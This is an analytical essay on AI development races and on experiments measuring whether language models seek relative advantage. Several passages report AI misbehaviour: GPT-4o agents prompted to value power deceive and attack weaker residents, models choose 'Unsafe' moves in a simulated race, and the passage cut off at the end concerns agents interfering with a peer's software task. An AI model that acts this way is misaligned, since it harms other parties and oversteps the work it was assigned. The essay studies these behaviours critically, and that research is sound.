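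To tell whether Washington wants security or dominance, we would need to see how it treats a sale that helps China's economy but not its military. Suppose Chinese hospitals wanted chips that could only be used to read medical scans, and agreed to inspections. A government worried about war should allow the sale, while one that wanted dominance should refuse it even if American companies lost a profitable customer. Refusing to sell ordinary AI chips is consistent with either motive, because a data centre that uses them for shopping recommendations can also use them to train military systems.

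Researchers could also examine whether the controls change when the danger of war does. It would support Powell's explanation if a reliable arms agreement made war less likely and Washington relaxed the controls without asking for anything else. If Washington kept them, its officials might want the lead for its own sake, or they might doubt that the agreement would last. Records of how they estimated American losses before deciding would help show their motive, since officials who want to protect the country should consider how much a control reduces the danger, while those who want dominance need only consider how far it sets China back.

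## AI development races: how hostility between developers lowers safety

Chip controls slow a rival down. An AI developer can also get ahead by speeding itself up, for example by skipping safety tests, and everyone then bears the risk that its system causes a disaster. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety developers would give up to win.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with e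 = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Enmity, e, can be pictured as the highest risk of disaster a team would accept to beat a rival that would otherwise succeed safely. The rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to the team, and winning by accepting a probability p of disaster is worth 1 − p, so the team accepts the risk whenever p is below e. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. An official who would do so even if the rival's AI were sure to be safe has an e of at least 0.1.

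### How much safety a leader can keep

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader keeps safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It prefers to overtake when s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to

s > D/e

The leader can therefore keep its safety at D/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, its safety is 0.2 when e is 1, which gives an 80% chance of disaster, and 0.4 when e is 0.5, which gives a 60% chance. When e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

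The e in this formula is the second team's, so even a leader with no ill will has to lower its safety to win if its rival is hostile. When e is 0.5, the second team sets its safety at 0.2, and the leader would lose if it set its own above 0.4.

Suppose two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Across the possible leads, the paper's formula then gives an average chance of disaster of 67% when e is 1, 42% when e is 0.5 and 19% when e is 0.2.

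### Enmity without ill will

Enmity is not the same as the relative weight r. Suppose a success gives the winner 1 and the loser b, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. A team with utility x − r·y values its own success at 1 − r·b and its rival's at b − r. Rescaling so that its own success is worth 1 gives

e = (1 − b)(1 + r)/(1 − r·b)

| What the loser gets, b | e when r = 0 | Leader's safety when D = 0.2 | e when r = 0.5 | Leader's safety when D = 0.2 |
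|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A team that cares nothing about its rival's payoff can still have an enmity of 0.5, because losing would leave it with half as much as winning. Disliking the rival's gain raises enmity further, but only if the winner gets more than the loser. If the weight the team puts on that dislike (r) is larger than the loser's payoff as a fraction of the winner's (b), enmity (e) rises above 1 and the team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave such teams out of their model.

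*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies x − r·y to an arms race, with each country's AI capability as its payoff, and concludes that competition drives both countries towards the lowest workable level of safety. But a country that slows down alone loses utility under this formula even when r is zero, because its own capability grows more slowly. The formula also has no term for disaster, so we can't use it to work out how much risk a country would accept to stay ahead.

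### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous. The following figures apply their formulas to teams with an e of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
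| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When teams know everyone's capabilities, even two strong teams will cut safety if their capabilities are close. However, full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting safety greatly speeds up a team's progress. If teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a disaster less likely.

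The danger of information also depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and recovers D/e as the limiting case without luck. When luck matters enough, public information becomes safer than private information, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. In the paper's main example, this happens when the chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 in score falls to about 65%.

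The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up the race. American officials couldn't check the claims, believed they were far behind, and built missiles faster. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Economists disagree about how the number of competitors affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a race in which everyone dies if anyone crosses an unknown threshold.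 He finds that the danger comes from having a second competitor, and that further competitors make the players less reckless. Perhaps this is because a player with a small chance of winning gives up little by holding back.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that want only their own profit. Each has a stake in the future that it loses in a catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that stake. The winner therefore ends up with four times as much as a loser, which corresponds to an e of 0.75 even though r is zero.

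The laboratories choose how fast to move from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

The laboratories hurry because they want the prize and because each ignores the losses its speed might impose on the others. If speed no longer helped a laboratory win, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If the laboratories instead took full account of each other's losses but still competed for the prize, it would fall to 33%. The contest for the prize explains between 39% and 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule, depending on which cause Gan removes first.

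These numbers don't measure how strongly the prize influences real laboratories. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into making AI more capable. If the starting risk is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the difference on average, rather than 65%.

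### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people completed a race in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

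The winner could then lose everything. The chance of this setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The setback did not harm the rival, unlike a disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the lowest cap and 56% under each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% cap would make people more careful than the 60% cap, but it didn't. People's choices in a separate gambling task also didn't predict how much risk they took in the race.

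By our calculation, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each in a race of average length (nine rounds). A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival expects 48.6 points under the 60% cap and 12.2 under the 90% cap, and leaves the rival with 5.4 in either case. She gives up 10.4 or 46.8 points to take 53.6 from the rival, which is worthwhile only if r is above 0.19 under the 60% cap or 0.87 under the 90% cap. Participants chose Unsafe equally often under both caps, much as the money burners ignored the price of burning.

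But a selfish player had a good reason to take some risk. If she chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds against a Safe rival, she would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, even under the 90% cap. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. The prize alone could explain many of the Unsafe choices, but Fernández Domingos and Han kept it at 100 throughout, so they could not measure its effect.

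The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. After a player had chosen Unsafe, a larger lead went with slightly higher odds of choosing it again. A simpler analysis that ignored this difference found no clear effect of position. The rival's last move was a much better predictor. If it was Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next roughly doubled, which could be due to fear of losing, retaliation or copying. Fernández Domingos and Han also turned to these analyses only after their original predictions had failed.

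### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models and compared them with the human participants:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of an Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Cap on the risk |
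| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Cap on the risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Cap on the risk |

The seventh, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest. GPT-5.4-nano took about as many risks as people did, but in a different pattern.

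In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which is consistent with falling behind making it take risks. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, the model instead chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues point out that Unsafe moves are faster, so a player that often chooses Unsafe tends to end up in front. Researchers would have to assign positions at random to find out whether a player's position itself affects its choices.

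The description of the executive affected choices far more than position in the race did. Changing it from the most cautious version to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that tells its AI agents to be bold may therefore get agents that race recklessly whether it is ahead or behind.

The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the table may have understood the game better, but we can't assume they chose Unsafe because they had weighed the prize against the risk.

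### When a rival's success is worth fearing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the first AI counts. Many people find this plausible because they expect advanced AI to speed up its own development. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that a country only months behind might never catch up, a warning quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the arms-race framing. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the contest with China is neither a race nor worth running. So far, being months behind has not put Chinese developers out of business. If the loser will still get 80% of what the winner gets, a developer with an r of zero has an e of only 0.2, and so much less reason to hurry.

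Enmity is also hard to measure. If a leader keeps a safety of 0.4 and is ahead by 0.2, the formula implies that its rival's e is 0.5. But if the lead is really 0.1, e is 0.25. Outsiders can rarely measure safety or leads that precisely. Asking officials what risk of disaster they would accept to beat a rival would be more direct, though they might not answer honestly.

A government may also have a high e for instrumental reasons. If it expects a hostile power to use advanced AI to coerce or conquer it, its e will stay high for as long as that danger lasts.

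Some developers say they also want to win because their rivals would be careless. This concern is separate from enmity, because e compares a team's own success with a rival's when both are equally safe. It is also a poor reason for a team that is behind to speed up, since that team can win only by being less careful than the leader by at least D.

Widening the leader's lead, as chip controls could, may make the race safer, but added hostility from the rival can cancel the gain. In the formula, raising the lead D from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts safety from 0.4 to 0.6 when enmity e is 0.5. But if the controls also raise the rival's e to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by Stafford's team finds that a larger gap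 lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### Sharing the prize and checking safety

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. Teams could also share the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits.

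Suppose a success gives the winner 1 and the loser 0.5, both have an r of zero, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the winner must give 0.1 to the loser, it keeps 0.9 and the loser gets 0.6. That lowers e from 0.5 to one third, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.54, because the greater chance of success outweighs the loss of a tenth of the prize. But as with the future transfers that Powell discussed, the rival may not believe the promise, because the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

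Greater fear of disaster has a similar effect. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, its rival's at 60 and a disaster at 0. Its e is 0.4, and a leader 0.2 ahead of it can keep a safety of only 0.5. If the team comes to see a disaster as −100, its e falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe, even though the team still values its rival's success at 60. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-country model in which losing control of AI can be worse than losing the race, and argues that self-interest could then lead both countries to accept a moratorium.

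Inspections can help even if enmity stays high. If inspectors held both teams to a safety level above 0.8, a leader 0.2 ahead could be completely safe at any level of enmity, because the second team would have to go below 0.8 to win. The inspectors would need to keep each team's capability secret, because in a race that depends little on luck, teams that discover they are close will cut safety where the rules still allow it.

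This works because safety and speed trade off directly in that model. But in Gan's model, a laboratory can do more safety work and still race. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by speeding up. Gan therefore doesn't expect much slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

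If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace that the common rule would set. Real laboratories would be tempted to delay publication or keep their best work secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly, if at all.

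## Language models choosing between points and a lead

The winner of the simulated race collected a prize, so a model may have tried to get ahead only to win it. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models a more direct choice between earning points for themselves and getting ahead of another model.

In each conversation, a model chose one of four options that each gave points to it and to a peer. The researchers then told the model that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. They then told it which option the peer had picked and let it change again. They had made up the peer's choice, so the model could not influence it. The four messages about standing and the four possible peer choices made 16 cases. With 56 pairings of models, that came to 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables.

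### Reading r from a choice

The "increasing gap" table offered these options:

| Option | Own points, x | Peer's points, y | Lead | x − r·y | Best when r is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | 5 − 7r | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 − r | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 + 2r | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | −1 + 6r | above 3/4 |

The cut-offs follow from the rule c < r·d. When the model moves from A to B, it loses 1 point and the peer loses 6, so the move is worthwhile when r is above one sixth. Moving from B to C, they lose 2 and 3, so the cut-off is two thirds. Moving from C to D, they lose 3 and 4, so it is three quarters.

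Choosing B is weak evidence of wanting a lead, because A is the only option that leaves the model behind. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which weights trailing (a) and leading (b) separately, a model with a > 0.5 and b = 0 would choose B out of envy. It would never choose C or D, since B already puts it ahead. Only a choice of C or D shows that a model will give up points for a larger lead, and that choice requires a very high r. A model with r = 0.6 would still choose B, even though it would give up 60 points elsewhere to take 101 from a rival.

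The other two tables are less useful. In the "constant gap" table, options A to D are (5, 7), (4, 2), (1, −1) and (−3, −5). B, C and D all give a lead of 2, so a model that wants to be ahead should choose B, which gives it the most points of the three. C and D are better than B only if r is above 1, meaning the model would give up more than a point to take one from its peer. In the "decreasing gap" table, the options are (5, 9), (4, 1), (1, −2) and (−3, −4). No option gives a larger lead than B, and a model would choose D only if its r were above 2.

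In the increasing-gap table, the lead grows as the model's own points fall. In the decreasing-gap table, the model has to choose between points and a lead only when choosing between A and B. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe both tables differently. They write that earning more points in the increasing-gap table also widens the lead, so the two motives agree, and they present the decreasing-gap table as the one that makes models choose between points and a lead.

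### What the eight models did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout the first two tables. Mistral Small 3.2 usually chose it too, while Grok-3-mini put its own points first. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to what the peer had done. Llama 4 Maverick was the most aggressive. In the increasing-gap table, it began giving up its own points to hurt the peer, which implies an r above two thirds on those turns. But in the constant-gap table, it escalated when told it was behind, as an envious agent would.

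The study's main example of spite is a conversation in which Qwen3-30B switched from A to C in the constant-gap table after its peer made an aggressive move. The switch lowered its own score by 4 points and the peer's by 8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues conclude that the model was putting its relative position first. However, B would have given it the same lead with a loss of only 1 point, so retaliation or a mistake explains the choice better than a wish to be ahead.

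A DeepSeek model made a stranger choice in the decreasing-gap table. When the peer chose D, the model also chose D, which earned it 7 fewer points than B and cut its lead from 3 to 1. Its stated reason was that this would stop the peer from exploiting cooperative choices. It also misread who was ahead, describing a result of −3 for itself and −4 for the peer as a difference in the peer's favour.

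The study's scores are hard to interpret. The "self-first" score is supposed to measure how much a model prioritises its own points, but its formula divides the points the model passed up by the range available. It is 0 for a model that takes the most points it can and 1 for a model that takes the fewest. The other two scores depend heavily on the table, as we can see from a model that always chooses B:

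| Score | Constant gap | Increasing gap | Decreasing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-first" | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| "Gap-focus" | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| "Peer-reduce" | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that models' concern with relative advantage fell in the increasing-gap table and recovered in the decreasing-gap table, where their efforts to reduce the peer's score peaked. A model that never changed its behaviour would produce the same pattern. The researchers also call Mistral cooperative for choosing B, but say that Claude and DeepSeek were maximising their relative advantage when they made the same choice.

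The prompt may also have encouraged competition. It described the task as a 100-point evaluation and told models whether they were leading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet justified choosing B partly by saying that a modest advantage was "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". A model that takes points from its peer after such a prompt may be trying to do what it thinks the user wants.

The study also gave models four questionnaires about envy, adapted from ones for people. When asked on one of them how much it resented GPT-5-mini for being cleverer, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the "audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating". But when asked to compare itself with a sibling, it rated itself more modestly than any other model did, and in the points game it mostly adapted to the peer's moves. Models mostly denied being envious when researchers asked them directly. These answers show what models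 write in response to a particular questionnaire, and a model that reads an envious sentence may just continue in the same tone.

### Models that split the pot

In research at the Federal Reserve, by contrast, most models offered another player close to half of a pot of money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that anyone can download. If the other player refused the offer, the model kept the whole pot, so it had nothing to lose by offering zero. Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

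Cook and colleagues used these offers to estimate Fehr–Schmidt weights, which they report as logarithms. These convert to a b of between 1.5 and 3.7 for every model except Maverick, at 0.17, and Gemma 3, whose offers varied too little to produce an estimate. The human weights they cite are about 0.4 and 0.5. A b above 1 is extreme because it means a model would throw away its own money to reduce its lead, even if the other player got none of it.

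The offers don't determine the weights very precisely. An equal split is the best offer for any b above one half, so the offers show only how quickly a model's choices become less frequent on either side of an equal split. Those two rates aren't enough to estimate a, b and the amount of randomness separately. For example, a b of 1.5 and an a of 2 with randomness of 0.3 predict exactly the same offers as a b of 1 and an a of 0.75 with randomness of 0.15. Most of these models therefore behave as if b is above one half, which is fairer than the average person, but we can't tell how far above one half it is.

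This game also can't distinguish a wish to dominate from selfishness. Offering nothing is best both for a selfish model and for one that wants the largest lead, so Gemma 3 and Maverick could be either.

Both studies included Maverick and Mistral Small 3.2, and their results partly agree. Maverick was more aggressive than Mistral in one study and less generous in the other. But Mistral's estimated weights don't predict its choices in the points game. In the constant-gap table, option A gives Mistral one more point than B but leaves it 2 points behind, while B leaves it 2 points ahead. With an a of about 1.7 and a b of about 2.3, Mistral should have chosen A, but it usually chose B.

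The models may also have confused this game with the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. The explanation from Microsoft's Phi 4 was that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, and Gemma 3's was that it was betting the other player would accept. But acceptance doesn't matter in this game. The models' training data probably included descriptions of the ultimatum game, so some of the equal splits may come from those.

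*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated weights for a Gemma model in the ultimatum game and found an a of 0.454 and a b of 0.542. These correspond to an r of 0.31 when behind and −1.18 when ahead, so the model gave more weight to avoiding a lead than to avoiding falling behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern. But a player with an a of 0.454 would refuse any offer below about 24% of the pot, and this model accepted any positive offer, so its real a must be lower than the estimate.

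In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models paid to punish unfair splits more often than people did, even when the split was only 16 to 14, and the price affected them less. An observer who saw only that these models gave up money to reduce someone else's payoff might wrongly conclude that they were trying to get ahead rather than punish unfairness.

### Differences between companies and generations

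In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in single-round games. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability.

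Little of this is evidence of a preference for being ahead. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. A player that cares only about its own points should defect in the last round, because the other player can't punish it afterwards. A positive r therefore isn't needed to explain GPT-5 Nano's behaviour.

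Cooperation in the last round is more revealing. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points so that the other gains 3, which is worthwhile only if r is below −2/3. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point so that the other gains 4, which is worthwhile only if r is below −1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, so on this reading it often acted with considerable goodwill. But Affonso notes that the Claude models may not have considered that defection in the final round can't be punished later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a selfish player building a reputation would.

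These results also show how quickly findings go out of date. Cooperation among Google's models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. *neuralFOMO* tested both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. By late 2026, newer models had replaced all eight models in that study and most of those in Affonso's, so we can't infer from either study how current models would choose.

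### How much depends on the wording

The same model can look selfish or generous depending on how researchers describe the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment that presented the prisoner's dilemma either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends, with the same payoffs. GPT-4 cooperated 0% of the time in the business meeting and 98.7% of the time in the conversation between friends. Llama 2 cooperated 3.3% and 91.3% of the time. The team had to read these rates off published charts, and both models are now very old, but newer work finds similar effects.

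Changing only the names of the moves can change how a model plays. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but played a mixture of both when they were called "Circle" and "Square". *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story made models more self-interested. *neuralFOMO* presented its choices as bare numbers, which may have affected its results.

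Cook and colleagues found that Mistral Small 3.1 advised a player to offer about 1% of the pot, but offered about 44% when told to play that role itself. When they disguised the game as a currency trade, the Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Invented personal backgrounds had little effect except on Gemma 3. The researchers could also shift offers without rewriting the game. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed between prompts that called for fairness and prompts that called for self-interest, then added that difference back while the model was deciding. Offers moved towards half the pot or towards zero, depending on the direction of the change.

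Instructions can have a still more direct effect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes experiments in which Google's Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to maximise their payoff for one round settled at the Nash equilibrium, where two agents each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. Other agents used the same model, but their prompt explained that everyone would gain from lower bids and suggested matching a cooperative opponent. These agents learned to bid much less, and two that both bid 0.1 would earn 0.9 each. Yao and colleagues describe them as adding the other's payoff to their own with a weight that can approach 1. That corresponds to an r near −1, while the one-round agents had an r of zero.

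Small changes in phrasing can affect a model's choices. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that a model could strongly favour a suggested default under one wording and almost ignore it under a trivial rewording. Similarly, in the race experiments, a new description of a company's executive changed how often models took risks.

Wording therefore probably explains much of why some models take points from a peer while others share a pot. It can't explain why models given the same prompt behaved so differently in Affonso's study. Those differences more likely come from training. The games also differ in what they can detect, since players in the Federal Reserve's game couldn't give up some of their own payoff for a larger lead, and in the prisoner's dilemma the same move is best for both selfish and competitive players.

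### Agents that value power

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town where they worked in factories and had to spend about one unit of cash a day to survive. They could also give each other gifts or attack each other. In some runs, the prompt told agents that they valued "power and control over resources, people, and outcomes". In others, it told them to reject power or to hold some other value.

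As more agents received the power prompt, betrayals rose from about 10% to about 30% of all acts of cooperation or betrayal. Across runs, the share of agents given the prompt had a correlation of 0.87 with both betrayal and deception. One agent noted that two residents were short of cash and called them "prime targets". It proposed an alliance to one of them and then attacked that resident.

The attacker gave up nothing, although this looks like dominance. A successful attack removes the victim and gives all its cash to the attacker, while a failed one has no effect. The chance of success depends on how much more cash the attacker has. An agent with 9 units that attacks one with 7 has an 88% chance of winning and an expected gain of about 6 units, enough to live on for six days. A purely selfish agent should therefore attack whenever it can, unless it fears how others will react. If we count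 only the cash that changes hands, an attack is worthwhile for any r above −1. Agents rarely attacked without the power prompt, which is more surprising.

The rules also give agents an instrumental reason to want a lead, because a richer agent is safer from attack and more likely to succeed when it attacks. The agent that attacked its would-be ally wrote that more cash would increase its influence and help it survive, which is how a state in Powell's model might have reasoned.

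Zhang and colleagues say that the agents' behaviour emerged without role-play, but they cast each agent as a resident with a given value and ordered it in the prompt, in capital letters, not to act out of character. The simulation shows what GPT-4o does when told to value power, but not that it values power without being told to. It also shows that a short instruction can be enough to make agents prey on weaker ones, which a company should take seriously if it tells its agents to dominate a market.

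### What a better test would look like

To find out whether a model wants a lead for its own sake, researchers should offer it choices in which it is always ahead and must pay to get further ahead. For example:

| Own points | Other's points | Lead | Best when r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16 | 3 | below −0.25 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | between −0.25 and 0.25 |
| 19 | 8 | 11 | between 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 17 | 4 | 13 | between 0.5 and 0.75 |
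| 14 | 0 | 14 | above 0.75 |

If the other player has not provoked the model, the model has a reason to choose any of the last three rows only if it prefers a larger lead. A second set of choices, in which the model is always behind, would measure envy separately. *neuralFOMO* told models they were ahead in half of its cases, but its scores average those cases with the rest.

The prompt should not mention an evaluation, a competitor or a winner. Researchers should present the same choices with different labels and in different orders, and check that the model can work out who would be ahead. If the model's r changes from 0.6 to −0.3 when "opponent" becomes "colleague", it has no stable preference to measure.

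Researchers could adapt the slider that psychologists use with people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes how the slider's six choices produce an angle, with anything below −12.04 degrees counting as competitive. Only one of those choices requires a person to give up points to widen a lead, so a test for models would need more choices like it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows the weight on inequality to be negative, so its estimates can show a preference for inequality as well as a dislike of it. It estimates the weights separately in three games, which lets researchers see whether a model's preferences carry over from one game to another.

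Points are also a poor substitute for money. A student can spend what she wins, but a language model has no use for points unless the prompt gives it one, and calling them a score encourages it to compete. Researchers could instead let an agent choose between allocations of web searches to itself and another agent working on an unrelated task. Having fewer searches would make it worse at its own task. If it accepted fewer so that the other agent would lose even more, it would be making a real sacrifice to get further ahead.

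## Scoring by rank: when AI agents and their designers gain from sabotage

The models in *neuralFOMO* won nothing by finishing ahead, but that is the goal in the tournaments AI researchers often use to find good strategies. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two famous tournaments for programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and singled out a simple program called tit for tat as the most successful. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, who has run a similar contest, argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that such tournaments can reward entrants for hurting each other.

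Suppose programs A, B and C all play each other, and the one with the most points wins a prize. If nobody does any harm, B will finish with 52 points, A with 50 and C with 40. But in its match with B, A can give up 1 point to make B lose 10. If it does, A will finish with 49 points and B with 42, so A will win. If the organisers had paid a dollar per point instead, A would have lost a dollar by harming B.

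Paying by the point is impractical, because it would reward people just for entering, and an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling law. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Each program plays everyone in the other group, but the organisers rank it only against its own group. If A and C are in one group and B and D in the other, A plays B but competes with C for first place. If A gives up a point to take 10 from B, its rank doesn't improve, so A has no reason to do it.

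This makes the tournament less informative, because in a field of 40 each program would meet 20 opponents instead of 39 (Oesterheld gives 19, which is one too low). Outsiders could also undo the remedy if the organisers publish the programs. Anyone could then run the old all-against-all tournament and announce an overall winner, and entrants who want that prestige would again have a reason to do harm. Keeping the programs secret and publishing only the ranks would prevent this, but then nobody could tell whether the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner.

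Whether the remedy is worth the trouble depends on the game and the number of entrants. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself. The problem also shrinks as the number of entrants grows, for the same reason that it did among Schaffer's firms. An entrant trying to beat the average of 39 others would give up a point only if doing so took more than 39 points from one of them. But a field of 40 may contain only two programs with a real chance of winning, and if those two can recognise each other, their match is close to zero-sum.

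### A reward that subtracts the peer's success

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested what language models do when the reward itself is relative. Two agents running the same model each had to finish a separate piece of software work by a deadline. If an agent's own result is x and its peer's is y, both out of 100, its reward was

R = (1 − λ)x + λ(50 + (x − y)/2)

At λ = 0, the agent's reward depends only on its own result, and at λ = 1 only on the difference. Collecting the terms gives a weight of 1 − λ/2 on x and −λ/2 on y, so

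r = λ/(2 − λ)

A λ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an r of one third, and a λ of 1 to an r of 1. At λ = 1, an agent that has failed gets 0 if its peer succeeds and 50 if its peer fails too.

The agents' instructions assigned them only their own work, but nothing stopped them from interfering with the peer's. Kanchi varied the reward, whether a list of possible moves included interference, and whether the agent read what interference would achieve. Each model played 52 times under each combination, and the table gives the number of runs in which an agent interfered:

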